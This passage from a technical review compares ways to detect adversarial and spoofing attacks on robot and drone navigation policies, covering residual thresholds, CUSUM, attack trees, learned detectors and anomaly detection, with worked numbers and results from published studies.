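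The method removes only one sector because Zhang and colleagues assumed that a spoofer can alter only a narrow part of the scan, normally within 8 degrees. They took that figure from an attack published in 2019. It may not hold for the mirror attacks of 2026, because a mirror 1 metre wide and 2 metres away fills about 28 degrees.

The map must also be up to date. A person half a metre wide and 2 metres away is not on the map and fills about 14 degrees of the scan. The software could treat the person as a spoofed obstacle and delete the sector containing them. Zhang and colleagues left moving obstacles for future work.

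### Thresholds on the residual

A threshold test measures the residual, $r(t)$, which is how far each reading is from its predicted value. The prediction may come from a map, past drives, or the robot's last position and speed. The simplest test raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a fixed limit.

A scan contains many numbers, and some vary more than others. The chi-squared test combines their residuals into one score:

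$$g(t)=r(t)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,r(t)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the residuals on clean data. If the residuals are independent, $g$ is the sum of their squares, with each residual divided by its standard deviation before squaring. If they also follow a bell curve centred on zero, statistical tables give the value that $g$ exceeds in only 1% of clean readings. For a single residual that value is 6.63, or about 2.6 standard deviations. For 36 independent laser beams it is about 58.6, while the average $g$ on clean data is 36.

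The test responds more strongly to changes spread across many beams than to a change in one. Shifting all 36 beams by one standard deviation raises the average score to 72, which is above the threshold. Shifting one beam by four standard deviations raises it only to 52.

This should make many digital attacks easy to catch. If each beam's reading has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the 17.5-centimetre shift in the FGSM example is almost nine standard deviations on every beam. But this only holds if the software can predict each distance to within about 2 centimetres. An error in the robot's position, a moved chair or a passing person makes the prediction much worse, and the engineer has to raise the threshold to avoid constant false alarms.

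The chi-squared test judges each reading separately, so it can miss a small error that lasts. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up residuals over time:

$$S(t)=\max\big(0,\;S(t-1)+|r(t)|-b\big)$$

The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it passes a limit. The allowance $b$ is slightly larger than the average clean residual, so the sum tends to fall back to zero when there is no attack.

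Suppose $b$ is 0.06 metres and the limit is 0.30 metres. Without noise, a constant error of 0.10 metres adds 0.04 to the sum at each reading. The sum is 0.28 at the seventh reading and 0.32 at the eighth, where it exceeds the limit and raises the alarm. The table compares this test with a fixed limit of 0.15 metres.

| Constant error | Fixed limit of 0.15 m | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | No alarm | No alarm |
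| 0.10 m | No alarm | Alarm at the eighth reading |
| 0.20 m | Alarm at the first reading | Alarm at the third reading |

The cumulative sum never detects the 0.05-metre error, however long it lasts, because each reading would lower the sum by 0.01 and the sum cannot go below zero. Reducing $b$ to 0.04 would eventually detect the error. But if clean residuals average 0.05 metres, the sum would also rise by 0.01 per reading without an attack and raise a false alarm at the 31st reading, about four seconds into the drive at seven scans a second.

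These tests give the same result for a 0.10-metre error whether it comes from FGSM, a mirror or a loose sensor mount. They therefore catch a previously unseen attack as easily as a familiar one with the same residuals. They miss attacks that keep the residual small, including those that also alter the prediction.

### Seven detectors on a real robot

In *A comprehensive approach, and a case study, for conducting attack detection experiments*, Sabaliauskaite, Ng and colleagues (2017) tested seven rule and threshold detectors on the Amigobot, a small wheeled robot with sonar distance sensors. The robot started 1.5 metres from a foam wall and drove towards it, slowing as it approached, until the sonar read 0.3 metres. Its speed was set by a simple formula, not a learned policy.

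The main attack added a constant to the sonar reading. When the attacker added 0.20 metres, the robot tried to stop 0.10 metres from the wall while its sonar read 0.30 metres. The Amigobot can lurch forward by itself when it is closer than 0.15 metres, and it hit the wall in all of these runs. Adding 0.05 metres made it aim to stop 0.05 metres too close. Another attack doubled the reading.

The first experiment compared four of the detectors:

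- **History limit:** compares each reading with the average at the same moment in past drives.
- **Movement limit:** does the same for the distance covered between two readings.
- **History sum:** applies the cumulative-sum test to the difference from past drives.
- **Physics sum:** predicts each reading from the previous reading and the robot's speed, then applies the cumulative-sum test.

The table gives the share of attacks that each one detected, averaged over three robots with ten runs each.

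| Attack | Distance from wall at start | History limit | Movement limit | History sum | Physics sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.20 m | 0.8 m | 100% | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| Add 0.20 m | 0.3 m | 100% | 67% | 7% | 100% |
| Add 0.05 m | 0.8 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Add 0.05 m | 0.3 m | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Double the reading | 0.8 m | 100% | 100% | 73% | 67% |
| Double the reading | 0.3 m | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

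The simple history limit did much better than the cumulative sum on the same residual, contrary to what the worked example suggests. One likely reason is that this robot's errors persisted even without an attack. In some runs, the robot started slowly and stayed behind the average for many readings. A cumulative sum adds up this harmless delay as it would an attack, so it needs a high limit to avoid false alarms.

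This problem did not appear in simulation, where all four detectors caught every 0.20-metre attack. The four include the history sum, which caught only 7% of one version on the real robots. Simulated runs varied so little that the team could set very tight limits.

A second experiment, on one of the robots, measured how long the alarms lasted. When the attack added 0.05 metres to the sonar reading near the wall, the history limit raised an alarm immediately, but the alarm lasted an average of 5.5 seconds. It stopped because the robot's controller responded to the false reading by moving the robot closer to the wall, until the sonar read 0.30 metres again. The robot was then 0.25 metres from the wall, but every reading matched the past drives.

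The physics sum stopped raising an alarm even sooner. When a 0.20-metre attack began, the reading jumped from 0.30 to 0.50 metres and raised an alarm. But the detector predicted the next reading from 0.50, so the next false reading almost exactly matched the prediction, and the alarm ended after one reading, or a tenth of a second. The jump from the 0.05-metre attack was too small to raise an alarm at all. The constant residual in the worked example therefore requires a prediction that the attack cannot influence.

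A fifth detector compared the sonar's readings with those of a second sonar beside it. It caught every attack in this experiment and kept its alarm on until the end of each run, because the attack altered only one of the sonars. The only attack it detected late, by 2.4 seconds, was the 0.05-metre attack that began 0.8 metres from the wall. The two sonars' readings differed more at a distance, so the team had set the allowed difference to 0.16 metres there and 0.05 metres closer in.

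These results may be better than a navigation robot would achieve. The history limit works only if the robot repeats the same drive, because it needs a normal reading for each moment. A robot that chooses its own route has no such record. The second sonar would help much less against a physical attack that affects both sensors.

The evidence on false alarms is also limited. In the first experiment, the team adjusted the limits until 20 clean runs of two minutes each produced no false alarms. Because those runs helped to set the limits, they were not an independent test. Even in an independent test, no false alarms in 40 minutes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about four an hour.

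Sabaliauskaite and colleagues then designed attacks around the limits of two cumulative-sum detectors. The first was the physics sum, and the second predicted each reading from its own previous prediction, without using the sonar to correct it. This keeps false readings out of the prediction, but errors in the physics model build up. An attack that began with tiny changes and grew exponentially drove the real robot into the wall without setting off the second detector. A similar attack on the physics sum made the robot stop 5 to 10 centimetres too close to the wall, and the alarm came only near the end of the attack or after it.

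The history limit and the second sonar caught most of these attacks, which shows that it is useful to combine detectors with different predictions. However, the attacker had not tried to evade those two detectors. Some attacks keep the residual at zero, so no test that relies on the residual can detect them.

None of the seven detectors was a trained model, so the experiments do not show whether a learned detector would have caught the small errors on the same robot. The map-based drone test does not show this either, because it compared the method only with an undefended drone.

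### How an attack tree works

The Amigobot detectors respond to readings after they arrive. An engineer also has to decide, before building the robot, which ways of altering readings to defend against. Security engineers often use attack trees for this, a method that Schneier (1999) introduced to many programmers in *Attack Trees*.

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top, and the branches below break it into smaller steps. An OR node succeeds if any step below it succeeds, while an AND node needs all of them to succeed. The engineer gives each step at the bottom a value, such as its cost, and works upwards. An AND node's cost is the sum of the costs below it, and an OR node's cost is the lowest of them, because a sensible attacker picks the cheapest route. In a patent filed in 1996, Schneier also described trees that use time, probability or yes-or-no values, and proposed using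 them to compare systems and divide a security budget.

*ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) lists threats to the TurtleBot3 Burger, the robot from the first section, in a version that a person steers with a game controller. ROS 2 is a widely used set of software for robots. It divides the work among programs that exchange messages on named channels. For example, one program publishes laser scans and another reads them.

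By default, any program that can reach the robot's network can publish on any channel, and the robot in this example uses an open wireless network. The threat model gives message alteration a risk score of 15, the highest possible. Its main remedy is SROS, a security extension that makes programs prove their identity and encrypts their messages. An attacker would then have to steal a program's credentials. The threat model is a draft, last changed in January 2021.

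Suppose an attacker wants the robot to receive a false scan. The tree has an OR node at the top and two AND nodes below it, with invented costs:

- **Send a false scan over the network:** gain network access (4) and create the false scan (1).
- **Shine a laser into the scanner:** buy the equipment (6) and find a place with a clear line of sight (3).

The network route costs 4 + 1 = 5 and the laser route costs 6 + 3 = 9, so the cheapest attack costs 5. If authentication raises the cost of network access from 4 to 12, the network route costs 13 and the cheapest attack is the laser route, at 9. The tree also shows that raising the cost of network access above 8 brings no further benefit, because both routes already cost 9 at that point.

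Now suppose that an attacker can get the same effect with a mirror for 2, but the engineer didn't think of mirrors.

| | Without authentication | With authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Network route | 5 | 13 |
| Laser route | 9 | 9 |
| Cheapest attack in the tree | 5 | 9 |
| Mirror, missing from the tree | 2 | 2 |
| Cheapest real attack | 2 | 2 |

In the tree, authentication almost doubles the cost of an attack, but the actual cost stays at 2 because the tree omits a route. The arithmetic is correct, and nothing in the tree shows that the route is missing.

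The TurtleBot threat model could leave a gap of this kind. Its examples of sensor spoofing are replacing the sensor or interfering with its wiring, and for this robot it describes a modified cable that switches the laser scanner off under some conditions. It recommends signing and encrypting sensor data, but this would not stop an attack that uses a mirror, because the scanner itself would measure the ghost points and send them in a properly signed message.

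The threat model also proposes automatic range checks on messages, but as a remedy for programs that publish bad values by accident. Moulard and colleagues expected these checks to need significant engineering.

The costs depend on who is attacking. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book excerpt on attack trees, bases its example costs on an attacker who hires others for each task. For a skilled attacker who works alone, time may be a better measure. A robotics student who already owns a suitable laser might pay almost nothing for the equipment that costs 6 in the example, which would make the laser route the cheapest even without authentication.

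### Attack trees for learned models

Ordinary attack trees have no node suited to perturbation methods such as FGSM, whose success depends on the model they target. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) adds nodes for these methods. An evasion attack alters a trained model's input to cause an error, and observation attacks are one type.

In their trees, an attack succeeds only if the attacker completes two parts. One is a method that fools the model, where any one of the listed methods will do. The other is a set of ordinary steps, such as getting information about the model and putting stickers on a road sign, all of which are necessary. The probability calculation follows the same structure:

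- For each method, multiply the error rate that it causes by a number for how easy it is to use.
- Take the highest result among the available methods.
- Multiply it by the probability of each ordinary step.
- Combine the complete attacks in a weighted average, with more weight on the types that attackers are likelier to use.

Suppose one method has an error rate of 0.8 and an ease of 0.9, for a product of 0.72. Another has an error rate of 0.9 and an ease of 0.7, for a product of 0.63. The tree uses the higher product, 0.72. If the two ordinary steps have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, the whole attack has a probability of 0.72 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0036.

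Yamaguchi and Aoki built attack trees for three image classifiers, which identified road signs, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and items of clothing. They ran 13 attack methods with 50 test images and measured how often each model made a mistake. They then calculated how four defences would change the overall attack probability for the clothing classifier.

| Defence | Calculated attack probability |
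|---|---|
| None | 0.00105 |
| Train the model on attacked images | 0.00158 |
| Make it harder to train a substitute model | 0.00104 |
| Make it harder to get access to the model | 0.000538 |
| Block users who send too many queries | 0.0000279 |
| Train on attacked images and block excessive queries | 0.0000131 |

Training on attacked images protected the model against most attacks that used its gradients or a substitute model, but it made the overall result worse. This happened because it raised the error rate under one attack that sends the model many queries, and the attack tree gave query attacks the most weight. Testing only the attacks that the defence handled well would have suggested that the training made the system safer.

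The other large improvements depend more on assumptions than on measurement. Yamaguchi and Aoki represented harder access by halving the probability of the access step, so the total roughly halved. They represented query blocking by giving any attack that exceeded the query limit a probability of zero, though an attacker with several accounts might get around that limit. They themselves also chose the ease scores, the weights and the probabilities of the ordinary steps. Only the error rates came from the experiment, which involved neither a robot nor a detector.

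To apply this kind of tree to a navigation policy, an engineer would have to replace each error rate with the share of drives that an attack ruins.

### Using a tree to place detectors

Before their experiments with the Amigobot detectors, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues drew an attack tree that also included faults, with the robot's failure to complete its task at the top. Below it were four ways to fail: hitting the wall, not reaching the stopping point, going past it, and driving too far in the other direction. Each could result from an accidental fault or a deliberate attack. The team studied hitting the wall and going past the stopping point because these were the most dangerous, and focused on cyberattacks on the sensors.

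After the experiments, they proposed attaching the two best detectors, the history limit and the second sonar, to the diagram's general node for sensor failure instead of the narrower one for cyberattacks on sensors. Both respond to a wrong reading, but neither shows whether a broken part or an attacker caused it.

This placement also helps with attacks that are missing from the tree. A detector that checks the distance reading can catch an unlisted attack, such as a mirror, if the attack makes the reading differ from the prediction by more than the limit. A defence such as authentication would not stop the mirror, because it blocks only one listed route.

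## Do detectors trained on known attacks recognise new ones?

Rules and thresholds need no examples of attacks, but a supervised detector does. To build one, an engineer records clean readings, attacks copies of them, labels each reading as clean (0) or attacked (1), and trains a classifier to predict the label. The classifier gives reading $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. Training usually adjusts the classifier to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

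$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label and $N$ is the number of readings. A confident correct score adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident wrong one adds a lot. The engineer then picks a cut-off for the alarm, often 0.5.

The classifier can lower its loss by using any difference between the two groups of readings, whether all attacks share that difference or it is specific to the one algorithm that produced the examples.

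### Learning the signature of one attack

FGSM moves every number up or down by exactly the full budget. Suppose that, with the 36 laser ranges and budget of 0.05 from the first section, it pushes the two beams in opposite directions in half of the 36 neighbouring pairs. The difference between the beams then changes by 0.10 in those 18 pairs, so a flat wall looks jagged. If clean scans contain about 6 jumps larger than 0.05, from door frames and furniture, a classifier could separate the training data perfectly by counting jumps and raising an alarm at 12.

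| Attack met in use | Jumps larger than 0.05 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | At least 18 | Yes |
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | About 6 | No |
| Phantom wall across eight beams | About 8 | No |

The phantom wall may change its eight beams by metres, but it adds only two jumps, as a real wall would. A neural network would probably learn subtler features than a count of jumps, but nothing in the loss penalises features of this kind.

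Policies retrained on attacked observations show a similar pattern. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a video-game policy retrained on FGSM attacks also resisted FGSM at other strengths, but that examples made by other methods can still fool a retrained model.

A detector is more likely to recognise new attacks if it looks for an effect they can't avoid. An attacker can choose how to alter the pixels or laser ranges, but an observation attack does immediate harm only by changing what the policy does. This is a reason to train the classifier on the policy's internal workings or actions instead of the raw readings, though different attacks may still change those workings and actions in different ways.

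### Attacks on a simulated drone

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer tried the first of these options in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 drone study mentioned earlier. In AirSim, a drone simulator that runs on a video-game engine, a quadcopter had to fly around obstacles to one of two goals, 20 metres ahead and 5 metres off the centre line. Its policy received five depth images made from laser scans, plus the distance and bearing to the goal. The policy set a forward speed of up to 1.5 metres per second and a turning rate of up to 45 degrees per second in either direction.

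The attacker had full access to the policy and used BIM to alter the depth images, but not the distance or bearing. The usual setting was 20 iterations with ε = 1, apparently measured in steps of 1/255 of the image's range. Since the image covers 0 to 100 metres, one step is about 39 centimetres. The paper's version of BIM has no clipping, so 20 iterations could change a pixel's depth by almost 8 metres, although the image looked nearly the same.

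The attack's effect depended on the drone's distance from the obstacle. At 3 metres, the attack changed the turning rate by about 25 degrees per second, and at 1.5 metres by about 62 degrees per second for most bearings to the goal. At 1 metre, it had no effect, possibly because the obstacle filled the image and left no edges for the attack to exploit.

The drone could recover from a single bad turn, so Hickling and colleagues attacked five steps in a row, starting at a random moment. Only 35% of these flights reached the goal. The paper compares this with a 97% completion rate without an attack, but the attack was not the only difference between the two conditions.

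| Attack | Potential field | Flights completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | On | 97% |
| None | Off | 80% |
| BIM for five steps | Off | 35% |

A potential field is an extra steering rule that turns the drone away from nearby obstacles. The experimenters switched it off during the attacks to represent a drone that could no longer identify obstacles. The effect of the attack alone is therefore the fall from 80% to 35%, which is still severe but is 45 points instead of 62. The paper gives no result for an attacked drone with the field on. Such a drone might have avoided some of the crashes if it had another way to locate the obstacles.

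### What Shapley values measure

The detectors in this study work from Shapley values rather than directly from the depth images. Shapley values divide the credit for a decision among the inputs that led to it. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed.

An input's contribution depends on which other inputs are already present, so the method averages over the possible cases. Let $F$ be the set of all inputs and $f(S)$ the policy's output when it has only the inputs in $S$. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

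$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Suppose a policy has two inputs, a depth image and a bearing to the goal, and its turning rates in degrees per second are:

- **Neither input:** 0
- **Depth image only:** 20 to the right
- **Bearing only:** 10 to the left
- **Both:** 4 to the right

Adding the depth image changes the turning rate by 20 when it is the only input and by 14, from −10 to 4, when the bearing is already present. Its Shapley value is the average, 17. Adding the bearing changes the rate by −10 on its own and by −16 when the depth image is already present, for an average of −13. The two values add up to 4, the actual turning rate. They show that the drone is turning gently because two strong influences nearly cancel, which can't be seen from the rate alone.

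Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for an image because the number of input subsets doubles with every pixel. Hickling and colleagues used DeepSHAP, an approximation that compares the policy's output for the image with its outputs for a set of reference inputs and passes the difference back through the network layer by layer.

On clean images, the largest attributions lay along the edges of obstacles. A column's right edge favoured a right turn and its left edge a left turn. Hickling and colleagues reasoned that an attack would shift importance from these edges to the pixels it had altered, and that this shift would be easier to detect than the tiny changes in the image itself. However, they report no results for a detector trained on the raw images, so the benefit of using attributions remains unmeasured.

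The idea had already been tried on image classifiers, with uneven results. Hickling and colleagues cite a 2020 detector by Fidel and others whose detection rate ranged from 12.6% to 100%, depending on the dataset and attack. Most results were above 90%.

### From 13 seconds to a fiftieth of a second

The drone study compared three networks. A fully connected network, which has no built-in information about how pixels are arranged, did little better than guessing in a preliminary test. The study used a convolutional network, which scans for local patterns such as edges, to analyse five images made of attributions. It used an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries information from one step of a sequence to the next, to analyse how the attributions changed over ten steps.

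| Detector | Accuracy | Time to compute attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 56% | 13.14 s |
| Convolutional | 80% | 13.33 s |
| LSTM | 90–91% | 0.019 s |

(The paper gives 91% in its abstract and 90% in its conclusion. It also gives about 21 seconds for the convolutional detector in one place and 13.33 in another.)

At 1.5 metres per second, a drone flies 20 metres in 13.33 seconds. The convolutional detector would therefore produce its first result when the drone should already be at the goal, long after a five-step attack had ended.

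Most of that time went on calculating 163,840 attributions, one for each pixel in the five images. To avoid this, Hickling and colleagues split the policy in two at a hidden layer that condenses the images into 48 numbers, before the policy combines them with the distance and bearing. They calculated attributions for those 48 numbers, using only the second half of the policy. This cut the number of attributions about 3,400-fold and the computing time about 700-fold. The LSTM added 0.001 seconds, so the whole check took about 0.02 seconds, during which the drone moves 3 centimetres.

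The LSTM detects sudden changes in the attributions rather than misplaced edges, because the 48 numbers do not form a picture. It was also trained on 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked examples, while the convolutional network was trained on 4,000 states. The higher accuracy could come from the sequence, the hidden layer or the extra data, because the study changed all three at once.

Both detectors use only the attributions for the turning rate, because the drone almost always flew at full speed. They also ignore attributions for the distance and bearing, which the attack did not change. An attacker who falsified the drone's position would change inputs that the detectors do not examine.

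### What the 91% does and doesn't cover

Accuracy is the share of all samples that a detector classifies correctly. The convolutional detector's test had 1,000 clean samples and 1,000 attacked ones. With equal numbers, accuracy fixes the gap between the detection rate $D$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{D+(1-F)}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad D-F=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

The paper does not report $D$ and $F$ separately. If the LSTM's test was also balanced, an accuracy of 90% could mean that it caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms, or all of them with false alarms on 20% of clean samples. If the errors were evenly split, the false-alarm rate was 10%. One example flight in the paper lasted more than 33 steps. At that rate, a clean flight of the same length would have about three false alarms, and the proposed algorithm stops the drone at the first one.

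Hickling and colleagues suggest that the convolutional detector missed attacks that barely changed the drone's behaviour. Only about 61% of attacks changed the turning rate by at least 30 degrees per second. A detector that caught exactly those attacks and raised no false alarms would have an accuracy of about 81%, close to the measured 80%. But without separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms, the match could be a coincidence. The LSTM must have caught at least 80% of attacks to reach 90% accuracy on a balanced test, so some of the weaker attacks are probably detectable.

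The convolutional detector was also less accurate on a new course. It scored 97% on its training data, 90% on data held back from training, and 80% on the test course. Part of the drop from 90% to 80% may come from the different course layout rather than a change in the attack.

The experiment trained and tested the detectors only on BIM, and the paper does not break down their accuracy by attack strength. The LSTM's 91% therefore does not show how well it would detect the optimal attack, a phantom wall or any other method absent from its training. An attribution-based detector might do well on those attacks because it examines how the policy reaches its decision, but it could just as easily have learned only how BIM disturbs the 48 numbers.

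### Predicting which obstacles mislead a path finder

Hickling and colleagues compare their detectors with a 2018 method by Xiang and others, for which they list a detection rate of 70%. That method dealt with an agent that used Q-learning, an early form of reinforcement learning, to find a path on a flat map. The attacker added small obstacles to the map.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) classify the same work as an attack in *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, a survey that Xiang co-wrote. The method predicts where on a clean map an attacker's obstacle would disrupt the path. It does not detect whether someone has altered a map.

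For each candidate point, the software calculates four features:

- **Energy point gravitation:** whether the point lies on the line from a chosen key point towards the goal.
- **Key point gravitation:** how close it is to the key point.
- **Path gravitation:** how close it is to the agent's original path.
- **Included angle:** the angle at the key point between the directions to the candidate point and to the goal.

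(Hickling and colleagues count five, adding a "placid point".) The score is a weighted sum of the features, $p=\omega_1f_1+\omega_2f_2+\omega_3f_3+\omega_4f_4$, and the software selects the ten highest-scoring points.

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most across the data. It does not use labels, so a feature that varies a lot can get a large weight even if it has little to do with whether the agent gets lost. The features reflect what the researchers already believed about harmful obstacles.

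The method's highest precision was 70%, meaning that at best 70% of the points it selected disrupted the path. This can't be compared with the drone detectors' 80% and 91%, which are accuracies at telling clean samples from attacked ones. The maps were also only 28 by 28 cells.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples*, trained a system to identify maps to which attackers had added obstacles. These attacks target value iteration networks, which have a built-in planning procedure. Added obstacles are a different problem from altered pixels, because a map with one more obstacle is still a possible map.

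### A cross-attack test from online shopping

The evidence on detecting attacks absent from training comes from another field, product recommendation. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) studied a learned policy that recommends products to Amazon customers. The policy makes each recommendation by following a path of length four through a network of customers, products and their connections. The attacker alters the numbers that represent a customer's situation.

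The detector examines the resulting path rather than these numbers. One network condenses the sequence of actions, and a second gives more weight to the most informative steps, then classifies the path as clean or attacked. Wang and colleagues chose this design because they expected different attacks to shift the policy's actions in similar ways.

The detector was trained on one version of FGSM, then tested on other versions and on three different methods. The ℓ₁ version changes only the input number with the steepest gradient, the ℓ∞ version changes every number by the same amount, and the ℓ₂ version changes each number in proportion to its gradient. JSMA picks out the few numbers that most affect the policy's choice, DeepFool looks for a small change that alters the choice, and the counterfactual attack swaps in part of another recorded situation. The table shows the results for beauty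 products, with the fall in a standard score for ranking quality in the middle column.

| Attack | Fall in recommendation quality | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ₁ | 51% | 89.0% |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 48% | 87.1% |
| JSMA | 45% | 79.3% |
| DeepFool | 40% | 84.0% |
| FGSM, ℓ₂ | 16% | 11.9% |
| Counterfactual | 2% | 89.5% |

(The paper names the ℓ∞ version as the training attack in one section and the ℓ₁ version in another. The detector scored almost the same on both, and it had not seen the other four in either case.)

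The detector recognised attacks from three unfamiliar methods but missed most examples of an attack closely related to the one it was trained on. Its success depended more on where an attack moved the policy's actions than on which algorithm produced the attack.

Wang and colleagues compared clean and attacked actions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections of data. Actions under the ℓ₂ attack were only 0.016 from clean actions, closer than two samples of clean actions were to each other (0.121). The ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ attacks were both about 0.6 from clean actions but only about 0.01 from each other, so a classifier trained on one would naturally catch the other.

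This explains the failure better than the successes. Actions under DeepFool were closer to clean actions (a distance of 0.177) than to actions under the ℓ₁ attack (0.458), yet the detector caught 84% of them. The detector must have used some difference that the overall distance does not capture. It also caught the counterfactual attack, which did almost no damage, so it was not simply detecting harm.

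The precision figures imply a rather high false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of clean and attacked paths, it is

$$F=D\times\Big(\frac{1}{\text{precision}}-1\Big)$$

For the ℓ₂ attack on beauty products, the precision was 60.5%, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 7.8% on clean data. The detection rate was 11.9%, only about 4 percentage points higher. The table shows the same calculation for all three product categories.

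| Products | ℓ₂ attacks detected | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 11.9% | 7.8% |
| Clothing | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Mobile phones | 59.3% | 19.3% |

On clothing, the detector flagged attacked paths barely more often than clean ones. That may not have mattered, because the ℓ₂ attack did not reduce the ranking score there. On mobile phones, the detector caught many more attacks but also flagged about one in five clean paths.

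Timing also affected detection, even for an attack that the detector caught well. In one series of tests on beauty products, the detection rate for the ℓ₁ attack fell from 91.2% to 40.1% as the share of attacked examples fell from 57.9% to 11.8%.

None of these percentages applies to a robot, because a false recommendation doesn't cause a collision and the detector classifies a path of length four instead of a continuous stream of movements. But the ℓ₂ result is a reason to treat even different versions of FGSM as separate attacks when choosing which attacks to withhold from a robot detector's training.

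### Tests on drones and other policies since 2025

Wu and colleagues still listed generalisation as a key challenge for defences in their October 2025 survey. Two papers, from June 2025 and September 2026, tested drone defences against withheld attacks, but they measured whether the drone kept flying, not whether a detector raised an alarm.

*ARMOR* (2025) trained one set of drone controllers only on false GPS positions, which introduce a slowly growing error, and then tested them with attacks on the gyroscope, which introduce rapid oscillations. The paper compared the ARMOR method with RARL, an older method that trains a policy against a learned opponent.

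| Withheld attack | ARMOR: missions completed | RARL: crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | 60% | 60% |
| Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 75% |

ARMOR crashed in fewer than 10% of missions in both tests, while RARL completed no missions under the gyroscope attack. The two errors change over time in very different ways, so this is a harder test than using BIM at a different strength.

*ASGARD*, which was compared with ARMOR earlier, defends against attacks on a drone's commands. When pitch was the only training attack, the drone crashed in 7% of missions with ASGARD and 35% with ARMOR. *ASGARD* reports that it also did better than ARMOR when gain was the training attack and pitch, roll and thrust were withheld, so its advantage did not depend on training with pitch.

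A controller can keep a drone flying through an attack without recognising the attack, for instance by making smaller corrections whenever the drone behaves oddly. A drone can also crash during an attack that a detector would have flagged at once. The mission results therefore cannot be converted into detection rates.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) tests detection at individual steps, but on backdoors in policies that play video games and simulated contests, including Pong and sumo wrestling. It trains the detector on some policies and tests it on others. This measures whether the detector works on a new policy, which would be useful to a manufacturer that retrains its robots regularly, but not whether it recognises a new kind of attack.

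## Can a detector learn from normal operation alone?

Anomaly detection uses no attacks in training, so engineers don't have to choose which ones to include. They record the robot's readings while nobody is attacking it. This data is easy to collect, since a TurtleBot3 produces thousands of laser scans in an hour of driving. A model then learns what these readings look like, individually or in short sequences. Once deployed, the detector scores how badly each new reading fits the model and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

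The model is often an autoencoder, which compresses a reading into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Because it is trained only on normal readings, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the error can serve as the score. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses this method to detect damage to a four-legged robot. The network learned only from the gait of an undamaged robot, and the threshold came from the mean and standard deviation of its errors on the training data. An attack detector can work the same way.

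A threshold set from training data is often too low, because a network reconstructs its training readings more accurately than new ones. Suppose the training errors average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the threshold is three standard deviations above that mean, at 0.035. If errors on new clean drives average 0.030 with the same standard deviation, the threshold is only one standard deviation above their mean, and about 16% of clean readings raise an alarm.

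### Do attacks look unusual?

Anomaly detection assumes that attacked readings look unlike normal ones. This holds in Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A good policy keeps the cart near the centre and the pole almost vertical, so its normal states are all similar. In 2022, Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues attacked a Cart Pole policy by adding random noise to the state it received (*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*). The noise could change the pole's reported angle by up to 2.4 degrees. The team rescaled each number so that its normal range ran from 0 to 1, which made any value outside that range a strong sign of an attack. Seven of the eight detectors they tried scored 1.00 against noise added at random moments.

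The assumption fails when an attacker can build false readings out of normal-looking ones. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, simulated a drone that finds its position from satellite signals and steers by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Counterfeit signals gradually move the reported position from the true one, $P_t$, to a point that the attacker has chosen, $P^{\text{tar}}$:

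$$P^{\text{spoof}}_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,P_t+\alpha_t\,P^{\text{tar}}$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over 50 steps. If the drone hovers 25 metres from the chosen point, its reported position moves by half a metre per step. If the drone often covers that distance per step in normal flight, neither a single reading nor a pair of consecutive readings looks strange. A detector could notice that the reported position stops moving after 50 steps, but by then the policy has been steering from false positions for all 50.

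This attack is hard to carry out because it requires precise timing and several transmission points near the drone. It changed the returns that the drone's Q-function predicted, so Panda and Guo monitored those predictions instead of the positions.

### A recurrent variational autoencoder

In the 2022 defence by Xiong and colleagues, a detector flags suspicious readings and a denoiser then estimates the true readings for the policy to use. Both networks are variational autoencoders with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which keeps a summary of earlier readings. The detector can therefore check whether a knee angle fits the current point in the stride, as well as whether it falls within the knee's range of motion.

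At each step, the detector works as follows:

1. The recurrent part combines the observation $o_t$ with its summary of the past.
2. The encoder turns the result into a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each number in a short code.
3. The network draws the code at random from bell curves with those means and standard deviations.
4. The decoder rebuilds the observation from the code. Call the result $\tilde{o}_t$.

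In its standard form, the training loss for such a network has two terms:

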